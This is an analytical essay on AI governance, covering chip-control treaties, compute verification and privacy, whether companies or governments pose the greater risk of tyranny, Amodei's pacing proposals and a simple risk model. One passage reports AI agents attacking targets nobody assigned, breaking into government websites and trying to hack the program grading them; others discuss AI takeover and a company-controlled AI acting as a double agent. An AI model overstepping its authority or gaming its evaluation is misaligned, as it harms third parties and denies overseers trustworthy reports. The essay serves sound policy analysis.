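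The comparison with controlled medicines works well for factories and wholesalers. It is less reassuring about ordinary people, because the rules for those medicines also cover sales to patients. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can read. The equivalent for AI would be a record of what each person asked a chatbot.

Nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Small chips are very inefficient for training large models, partly because they take too long to exchange data. The largest training run yet spread across different places was only about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably organise this, but it could not do so in secret.

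Alexander concedes three costs to freedom:

- The chip industry would become one of the most heavily regulated.
- If the world were on course to make about twice as many consumer devices as now, governments might have to tax or cap them until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI.
- Companies could no longer train new open-weight models, though Alexander thinks they might have become too expensive to give away by then.

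He also doubts that foreign competition would protect Americans from censorship as well as the authors hope. He expects that foreign AI companies would all obey if the US government ordered them to block American users. Mostly only people who were good with computers could get around the block, using software that disguises their location.

### How many chips can a government afford to miss?

Plan A needs no house-to-house searches because it tolerates some cheating. But in the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so hiding 1.5% of it would mean hiding the equivalent of three million H100s. When China cheats in the scenario, its secret project is smaller, with the equivalent of about 500,000. Either is far more than the 29,000 H100s that could, in 100 days, reach the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

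A cheat could therefore train a model like today's best ones. The paper relies on cheating being too slow to matter. It calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes very fast progress by doing AI research.

Better training methods would make this harder to rely on. If a dangerous model needed 29,000 chips at first and that number fell by two-thirds each year, it would need about 120 after five years. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a small city from its electricity use, but to find 120 chips they might have to search universities and office buildings. Alexander accepts that once a laboratory's ordinary equipment can train a dangerous AI, nobody can enforce the deal. He adds that stopping technology from reaching that point might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one reason Plan A aims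 to finish its work within a decade or two.

Chip controls need not involve mass surveillance at first, but a government that wanted to keep them working for 50 years would probably have to watch far more people. How far surveillance grew would depend largely on whether the government let the controls lapse, and Higgs's history of emergency powers suggests that it might not.

Some of Plan A's critics would restrict ideas as well. One proposed that only researchers with a security clearance should learn about advanced AI methods, mainly because this would slow research and delay superintelligence. One of Plan A's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to the idea if there were enough political support. Plan A itself would regulate more than data centres. It would limit the number of robots and confine industry that relies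 heavily on AI to special zones monitored by all the countries involved.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

Alexander argues that the Trump administration had already introduced stricter chip controls than many of Plan A's critics realise. He lists five, says the administration enacted them all in January 2026, and notes that hardly anyone complained. They come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did impose versions of them, but only on companies that want to export certain chips to China or Macau.

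| Alexander's description | What an exporter has to do |
|---|---|
| Check customers' identities, and prove that customers check theirs | Confirm that no military or other banned user is involved, describe how the buyer screens remote users, and list any from eight countries, including China and Russia |
| Certify that customers won't disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without telling the government | Make sure that a buyer who rents out computing will not transfer such parameters to undisclosed users or without permission |
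| Certify the physical security of customers' customers | Describe the physical security of the final buyer |
| Send all chips to an independent laboratory | Have an independent American laboratory check each shipment, though it may test only a sample |

The rule also loosened the government's policy on exports to China. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licences for these chips. It now decides case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets the conditions. Those conditions do not apply to an American university that buys the same chips for its own laboratory.

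Alexander mentions that the rules were part of a plan to sell chips to China, but his list reads as if they applied to every sale. He also exaggerates when he calls them a "substantial fraction" of the way to Plan A. The bureau expected about 100 extra licence applications a year, whereas Plan A would cover almost every AI chip in the world. The rules do show that officials can demand information about a buyer's customers without watching the general public, but they are poor evidence that Americans have already accepted such controls at home.

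### Who could read the conversations?

Alexander also argues that AI users have little privacy now. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, meaning that providers would store neither users' prompts nor the model's answers, and Alexander considers this an improvement.

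*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the promise is very thin. Almost all AI use would take place in monitored data centres, where the critic expects governments to have physical access to readable text through taps on the optical cables. Because of the ban on new open-weight models, people could not escape by running an equally good model at home. The critique also reports that Plan A sets three worldwide caps, measured in H100-equivalents:

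| Data policy | Cap on computing power |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| A weaker, probabilistic version | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

If the world used all three in full, one in a million units of computing would have the full guarantee, and about one in a thousand would have the weaker one.

These fractions make the plan look slightly worse for ordinary users than it is. The cap of 100 million would allow one H100-equivalent for every 80 people on Earth, which is enough for a great deal of conversation with AI models. But the critic says that only relatively weak models would run under the privacy rules. Somebody could ask a weak model about an embarrassing illness and stay fairly private, but an opposition party wanting the best available campaign advice would have to use a system the government could monitor.

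The critic's other main objection is that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal on chips, but nothing similar to enforce the privacy rules. China would also have good reason to complain if the United States secretly trained a dangerous AI, but it would lose nothing if the US government read Americans' conversations.

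Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under every other plan his group considered, except a complete shutdown of AI development. He expects that without Plan A, fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and the public would know much less about how they train and use it. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more computing under zero data retention.

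If Kokotajlo is right to concede this, a government could control chips through inspections without adopting the provisions that most alarm libertarians. But it would have to accept other dangers. When a reader objected that open-weight models would let terrorists engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

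Other defenders of the plan point out that the American government can already demand recorded conversations from AI companies. But today an official has to give the company a legal reason, and the company can challenge the demand in court. An official with direct access to the hardware might be able to get the conversations without asking the company.

### Why chips are not like uranium

A computing expert who advised the US government on chip exports has a deeper objection to the nuclear comparison. In large quantities, uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it from the mine to the power station without needing to know who uses the electricity or why. AI chips, like electricity, are general-purpose, and hospitals, film studios and banks might all use the same kind. The expert concludes that governments cannot control chips as strictly as some people propose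 without intruding on the privacy of everyone who depends on the chips.

He spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the most dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but he fears controls so strict that whoever ran them could make their power permanent, especially while democracy is weakening in many countries.

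The nuclear comparison still partly holds despite this objection. An official who counts the chips in a data centre learns no more about its users than a nuclear inspector learns about the people who use a plant's electricity. Surveillance becomes a concern when the official also has to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and answer a million people's questions the next.

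### Detecting a training run without reading messages

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run and the later uses of a model as separate things that one country might have to prove to another. Proving one takes very different information from proving the other.

| What an inspector wants to know | What the inspector needs | Does it reveal conversations? |
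|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | No |
| Are the chips training a model or serving users? | Logs, patterns of network traffic, electrical measurements | No, but logs may show who used AI and when |
| Is the data centre running only approved models? | A random sample of its work to run again | Only the sample, which can stay inside a sealed system |
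| Is anyone using AI for a forbidden purpose? | The text, or a program's verdict on it | Yes, unless the inspector sees only the verdict |

Training an AI model produces different data traffic from ordinary use. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other for weeks and send little to the outside world, while a chatbot constantly receives and sends short messages. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies an even less intrusive sign, the electric current a chip draws, as a way to check whether the chip is doing the job its owner declared.

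Logs of what chips do could reveal more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record every job their chips run and publish the totals, so that outsiders can see how much computing goes into making AI more capable. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, the record of a customer's conversation includes an account code and the length of the text, but not the words. Such records can still be sensitive, like the phone records that the US government collected under the Patriot Act. For example, a log might show that a civil servant used an AI system heavily on the night before a leak.

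To check the logs, inspectors could put devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these devices compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and the data centre's operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed facility. Computers there repeat the work and report only whether it matches what the operator declared.

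Inspectors would need to check only a small share of a data centre's records. If 1% of the records concealed forbidden work, a random sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those, whether the data centre had a million records or a trillion.

Lawfare describes the general idea as letting one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. The United States and China could use this to check each other without giving away business or military secrets.

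But these methods mainly protect a data centre from a foreign rival, and do much less to protect an American user from the American government, which could order the operator to hand over the data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also has the operator store the readable data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, which conflicts with zero data retention. This may be one reason Plan A allows so little computing under the strictest privacy rule.

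A government could also use the same equipment for other purposes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says that such a system could tell training from ordinary use and check that people were using approved models only for permitted purposes. A government that began by looking for secret training runs could therefore expand the list of forbidden uses without installing anything new. The people who designed the hashes cannot prevent this, so a court or legislature would have to.

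### Is the technology ready?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some other AI activities would be harder to check. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring devices on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Traffic between the chips inside is harder to monitor because there is much more of it.

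Stronger forms of privacy are further from practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the computer's owner, is not yet practical for training or running the largest models at scale. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove mathematically that it had run a particular model without revealing anything else, but producing one has usually taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

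Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to verify where their chips are, but it has not said when the requirement will start. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not which building it is in.

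Much of the engineering for Plan A has barely begun. According to *Fides*, an open-source project to test some of the technology, the hardware company Amodo Design graded 17 pieces of necessary work and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

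People who dislike both surveillance and shutdowns face an awkward choice about whether to support research on verification. Governments might abuse verification methods, but without them, a government that panics after a disaster will have only cruder ones.

### Who decides when to halt the chips?

The LessWrong critic also complains that Plan A describes how each country could destroy the other's computing power but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the scenario, governments argue and threaten each other until a majority, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout", considers a training method unsafe, and then they prohibit it. Trade treaties, by contrast, set up panels to hear disputes so that countries do not have to fight over each one.

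The threat of destruction may also be less stable than the nuclear version. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know what it means, but no instrument can show that an AI project has become too dangerous, and the experts who would have to decide often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain by destroying everyone's. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres would tempt governments to strike first in a crisis.

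Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly accept a better system for making decisions. He thinks even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race. But the missing procedure is a serious gap for anyone worried about tyranny, because people can challenge a decision much more easily if they know who is supposed to make it and on what grounds.

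Friedman doubts that the deal would last in any case. The paper itself estimates a 3% to 15% chance that anything like Plan A will happen, and a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would begin with smaller agreements, such as ones allowing visits to declared civilian data centres, and give countries a way to withdraw. This would let citizens see how their governments used a limited power before granting a larger one.

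One reader of the LessWrong critique argued that no plan of this kind can avoid concentrating power. For any plan that protects the public, the reader said, there is a similar one without the protections, and the governments in charge would prefer it. They could agree to leave out zero data retention, for example. Kokotajlo answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that control by several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than control by one global dictator. The critic doubted that democracies other than the United States would have any real say, since China would not agree to a system in which they could outvote it.

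## Is a company or a government more dangerous in control of AI?

A government has an army, a police force and the power to tax. An AI company has none of these, and the police can arrest its chief executive. Companies are also much smaller. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, while the largest national economies account for up to a quarter. For now, a government is far better placed to rule people by force. Those who worry most about companies think AI could change this within months.

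### How much is a three-month lead worth?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software companies already use AI to find flaws before hackers do, and auditors may need it to spot automated fraud. Eventually, every army would depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

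People can use AI to defend against AI attacks as long as they can get AI about as good as the attackers'. At present they can, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. One company's AI might then be so far ahead that no other AI could defend against it, and people would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

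Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months. A company with a three-month lead is half a doubling ahead, so its AI is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival's. Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster, so that capability doubles every 18 days. The rival reaches the same point three months later, but by then the leader's AI has doubled five more times and is 2^5, or 32, times as capable as the rival's.

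| Speed of research | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| As before | 1.4 times the capability |
| Twice as fast | 2 times |
| Five times as fast | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 32 times |

These figures are only an illustration, since no scale gives "32 times as capable" a clear meaning. They also depend on the leader having enough chips and on rivals being unable to steal or copy its work. Copying is easier when a company sells its best model, because rivals can train their own models on its answers.

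Cotra thinks the leading company could use such an advantage in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government until the police and the armed forces depended on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to obey its own chief executive, the government would be controlled by double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

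The evidence on whether AI research is speeding up is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. But Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

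Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both reports could be right, because they measure different things at different companies. If they are, the difference between the companies also matters. Suppose two companies start with equally capable AI, and one company's AI doubles in capability every three months while the other's doubles every six. After a year, the first company's AI would be four times as capable as the second's.

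So far the evidence fits the top two rows of the table. A factor of two is a large commercial advantage, but it would not let a company defeat an army. Cotra warns about what happens if the speed-up continues, and METR's estimate is some evidence that it has begun.

### Could a government stop the company in time?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

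The 23% figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and somebody solving the alignment problem. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, the 23% falls to about 9%. The figure also excludes milder kinds of tyranny, such as rule by a party with a few hundred powerful members.

nonplus is open about how rough the numbers are. The ranges are wide, and the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model that takes more detailed gut feelings as its input. It would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 23% and, say, 15%. The ranking of the routes is more useful because there is a reason behind it that other people can examine. A company has to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

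That reason depends on what the government can see. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it also means that the public and most of Congress don't know how quickly the company is moving. A company that kept its best model to itself would be even harder to judge from outside.

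The answer also depends on how quickly the government can act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If capability doubled every 18 days, it would increase about a thousandfold in the six months that Congress might take to pass a law. A president using emergency powers can act much faster. So in a very fast race, the person most able to stop a company would be a head of government acting without the legislature, and nonplus considers heads of government the larger danger.

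A government may also hesitate to stop a company that it depends on. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch the service on around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Ukraine had no comparable supplier to turn to. Similarly, an army can replace an AI company that refuses a request if other companies have similar AI, but not if that company is far ahead of them.

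Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks governments would not wait that long. Linch considers it much more likely that the state will partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the president's officials will decide which models come out and what values they have. This worries Linch too, because it would concentrate power in the government instead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest contest between a government and an AI company so far began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that officials consider a danger to security.

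Officials had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

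The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Cotra fears something similar. An army that runs on Claude depends on whoever can retrain Claude, and a general would be right to worry about that even if the company's current leaders were trustworthy.

But the Pentagon did not need the designation to avoid depending on Anthropic. In July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could have given the work to one of the others. By calling Anthropic a security risk, officials also warned all other suppliers what might happen if they set conditions. Patel feared that officials would stretch vague laws this way, and the California court agreed with him about one of the two laws.

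The American government also seemed stronger than Anthropic in the dispute. It could punish one of the world's leading AI companies for saying no, and Anthropic had no similar way to punish the government. But the punishment did not ruin Anthropic. Karpf noted in September that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

Companies have far less protection in an autocracy. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted a share sale by his company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history, and Ma was not seen in public for almost three months. He did not take the regulators to court. Whether a government is dangerous in control of AI therefore depends a great deal on whether judges can still rule against it. In Anthropic's case, they did so in one of two rulings.

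### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a sign of much friendlier relations between the government and the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes the president as calling it "almost like a constitution in a way".

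A constitution normally gives someone the power to enforce it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that Trump's AI accord, or "constitution," leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. He concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

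Görgen also points to the timing. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that in the middle of the year its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. A board cannot discipline its company for something that nobody there has noticed.

Amodei is more positive, and says that the accord recommends steps similar to the independent evaluation he had asked for. A libertarian could also like that the accord is voluntary, because officials could punish a company for its opinions by withholding a licence, but they cannot use a voluntary agreement that way.

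The accord is still a poor protection against the route that worries nonplus, in which a head of government and a leading company work together. A president and six chief executives agreed on it among themselves, and they can quietly ignore it in the same way. Nothing suggests that they were planning to seize power. But the accord relies on the company to restrain itself and on the president to object if it doesn't, so it offers no protection when both want the same thing.

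### Amodei's plan to slow down

By then, Amodei had proposed something stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons why the industry should slow down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

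The September plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

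Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November Amodei asked for legislation that would require them at every company, along with risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous models. He also proposed that a company that had built a much more capable model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait.

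The speed limit is directly relevant to Cotra's worry because a company's lead grows fastest when it can immediately use each new model to develop the next. If waiting periods reduced a tenfold speed-up to a fivefold one, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of 5.7 instead of 32.

The real effect would probably be smaller. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can fully take over AI research by about two months, under the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay such AI by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by six weeks, but its research continues in the meantime, and Lifland's group estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only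 two or three days. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Amodei's rules would slow the leaders a little without stopping one of them from pulling ahead.

### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier. The conservative commentary *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (Patriot Post, 2026) likewise asks who would benefit most from the rules.

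This argument has some merit. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so new rules would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. Limits on the pace of AI development can also benefit whoever is ahead.

But a company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for different rules. Big companies that seek regulation often want one mild federal law that replaces fifty state laws and shields them from lawsuits. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says instead that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate, agrees on both points.

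Karpf also accuses Anthropic of self-interest, but he thinks it wants too little regulation by anyone but itself, whereas Sacks thinks it wants too much. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that good intentions are easily compromised when so much money is at stake. He notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. He would rather have public agencies use the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said that the commission could be much more aggressive.

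His best argument is about the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sit inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate those supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that at the next desk would eventually apply to join the company, which would give them a reason not to offend it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's role as the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

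The November plan answers part of Karpf's objection to the September one, because a law would require the evaluators and an agency could act on their findings, but it does not address the salaries. Bank supervisors also leave for better-paid jobs at banks, and they failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Governments could bar evaluators from working for a company for a few years after inspecting it, but would then have to pay them enough to accept the restriction.

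### May competitors agree to slow down?

The companies might instead agree among themselves to slow down, without a law. But American law has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890, and an agreement to improve a product more slowly looks a lot like one. Amodei admitted in September that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver.

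On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the subscribers allege the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounts to an illegal deal between competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

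The subscribers will have trouble proving that the companies made a deal. The Supreme Court decided in 2007 that showing competitors behaved alike is not enough, since each may have had its own reasons. If the companies did make a deal, a concern for safety might not excuse them. In 1978 the court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that Congress must decide whether to limit competition for the sake of safety.

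It would be strange to let four companies decide together how fast a technology as important as AI may advance, even if they decided wisely. But if only the government may set the pace, officials gain a power over the whole industry that they could use for other ends. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. For example, guidance would let companies share a method for testing models but not agree on a release date.

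### Must democracies lead?

Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. If somebody is going to have the most powerful AI, he would prefer it to be a country with elections and courts. He supports safety talks with China but also wants strict controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills intended to do that.

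nonplus's estimates give this view some support, since an autocracy that overtakes the democracies is one of the two largest routes to rule by a few people. An autocracy has already done much of the work. Its ruler does not have to defeat any courts or win over an opposition, and needs only to replace the people who might still disobey.

The argument is much harder to accept if a democratic leader and an AI company could take over together, which is the other large route. A democracy that races ahead would then reduce one danger by increasing the other, and voters would be relying on the leader not to use a power that nobody could resist. Amodei himself is unsure that they should, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

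The United States is the one historical case of a democracy holding a decisive weapon alone. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to rule the world. This is encouraging, but an atomic bomb is almost useless for governing the country that owns it. President Truman could not have used one to arrest his opponents or win the 1948 election. An AI workforce could help a president do both, and it would remain in place after a war, whereas most American soldiers went home after World War II.

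Lifland opposes racing China because he expects alignment to take much longer than the American lead will last, so winning might only mean being the first to lose control. His group wants a pause but has a fallback if that does not lead to a deal. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the United States would continue as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

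That fallback is closer to Amodei's position than it seems from their argument, because both would rather the United States stayed ahead if China refused to stop. They disagree about whether to find out first if China would refuse. Amodei treats an agreement as desirable but unlikely to settle much, while Lifland thinks there is little chance of making the risk small without one. The democracies would lose some of their lead by pausing if Lifland is wrong about China's willingness, but if Amodei is wrong, they would have raced China when it was prepared to stop.

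## How should tyranny be weighed against misuse and misalignment?

Stricter control of AI could prevent some disasters and make others more likely. People can compare two policies by estimating how likely each disaster is under each policy, multiplying each probability by how bad the disaster would be, and adding up the results. They still have to judge which estimates are right, but they can see which ones they disagree about.

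### A simple model

Suppose that AI could cause three disasters, and that at most one of them will happen. A misaligned AI might kill everyone or take permanent control. Somebody might misuse AI to cause a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers, such as an engineered plague. Or a small group might use AI to set up a lasting tyranny. These are invented probabilities for two policies:

| Disaster | Light regulation | Strict control | Change |
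|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Catastrophic misuse | 5% | 2% | −3 points |
| Lasting tyranny | 10% | 17% | +7 points |
| Any of the three | 25% | 24% | −1 point |

Give misalignment and misuse a badness of 1 each, and call the badness of tyranny t. The expected harm is then:

- 0.15 + 0.10t under light regulation
- 0.07 + 0.17t under strict control

Strict control removes 8 points of misalignment and misuse and adds 7 points of tyranny. It is therefore worse only if tyranny is more than 8/7 (about 1.14) times as bad as the other disasters.

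Nobody knows the real probabilities, and small changes to the invented ones reverse the answer. If strict control cut the risk of misalignment only to 7%, the threshold would fall from 1.14 to 0.86, and someone who thought tyranny exactly as bad as extinction would have to oppose strict control instead of favoring it.

### Does control make tyranny more likely?

Some defenders of open models doubt that control would reduce misuse much, because it would also weaken defenders. But the deepest disagreement is about whether control would raise or lower the risk of tyranny, shown in the third row. If strict control lowered that risk from 10% to 7%, all three risks would fall, and control would be better however bad tyranny was. If it raised the risk to 25%, control would be worse even if tyranny were only a little over half as bad as extinction.

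In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will persuade countries to unite under a world government, which might then become totalitarian. The writer Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors would search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a world government might do far more than search freezers.

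Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also said how that number would change in different circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
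| Genetic screening becomes cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan acknowledges that these are guesses, but they make the libertarian argument unusually precise. In his estimates, lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single world government as in a world that keeps all its countries, and the same technology is more than three times as dangerous when governments control it.

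Plan A argues that light regulation already carries a large risk of tyranny, and that controls that let rivals catch up would reduce it. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo said that superintelligence would be extremely effective in a country's internal political struggles. He thinks there is a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects an uncontrolled race to end in "oligarchy or extinction".

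In 2008 Caplan considered a similar scenario, suggested to him by Bostrom, in which one country uses a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. He replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough. That argument was reasonable when technology spread faster than any one country could exploit it, but it is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of three months might then be enough. Caplan and Kokotajlo fear much the same outcome, one power with no rivals, but disagree about what would lead to it.

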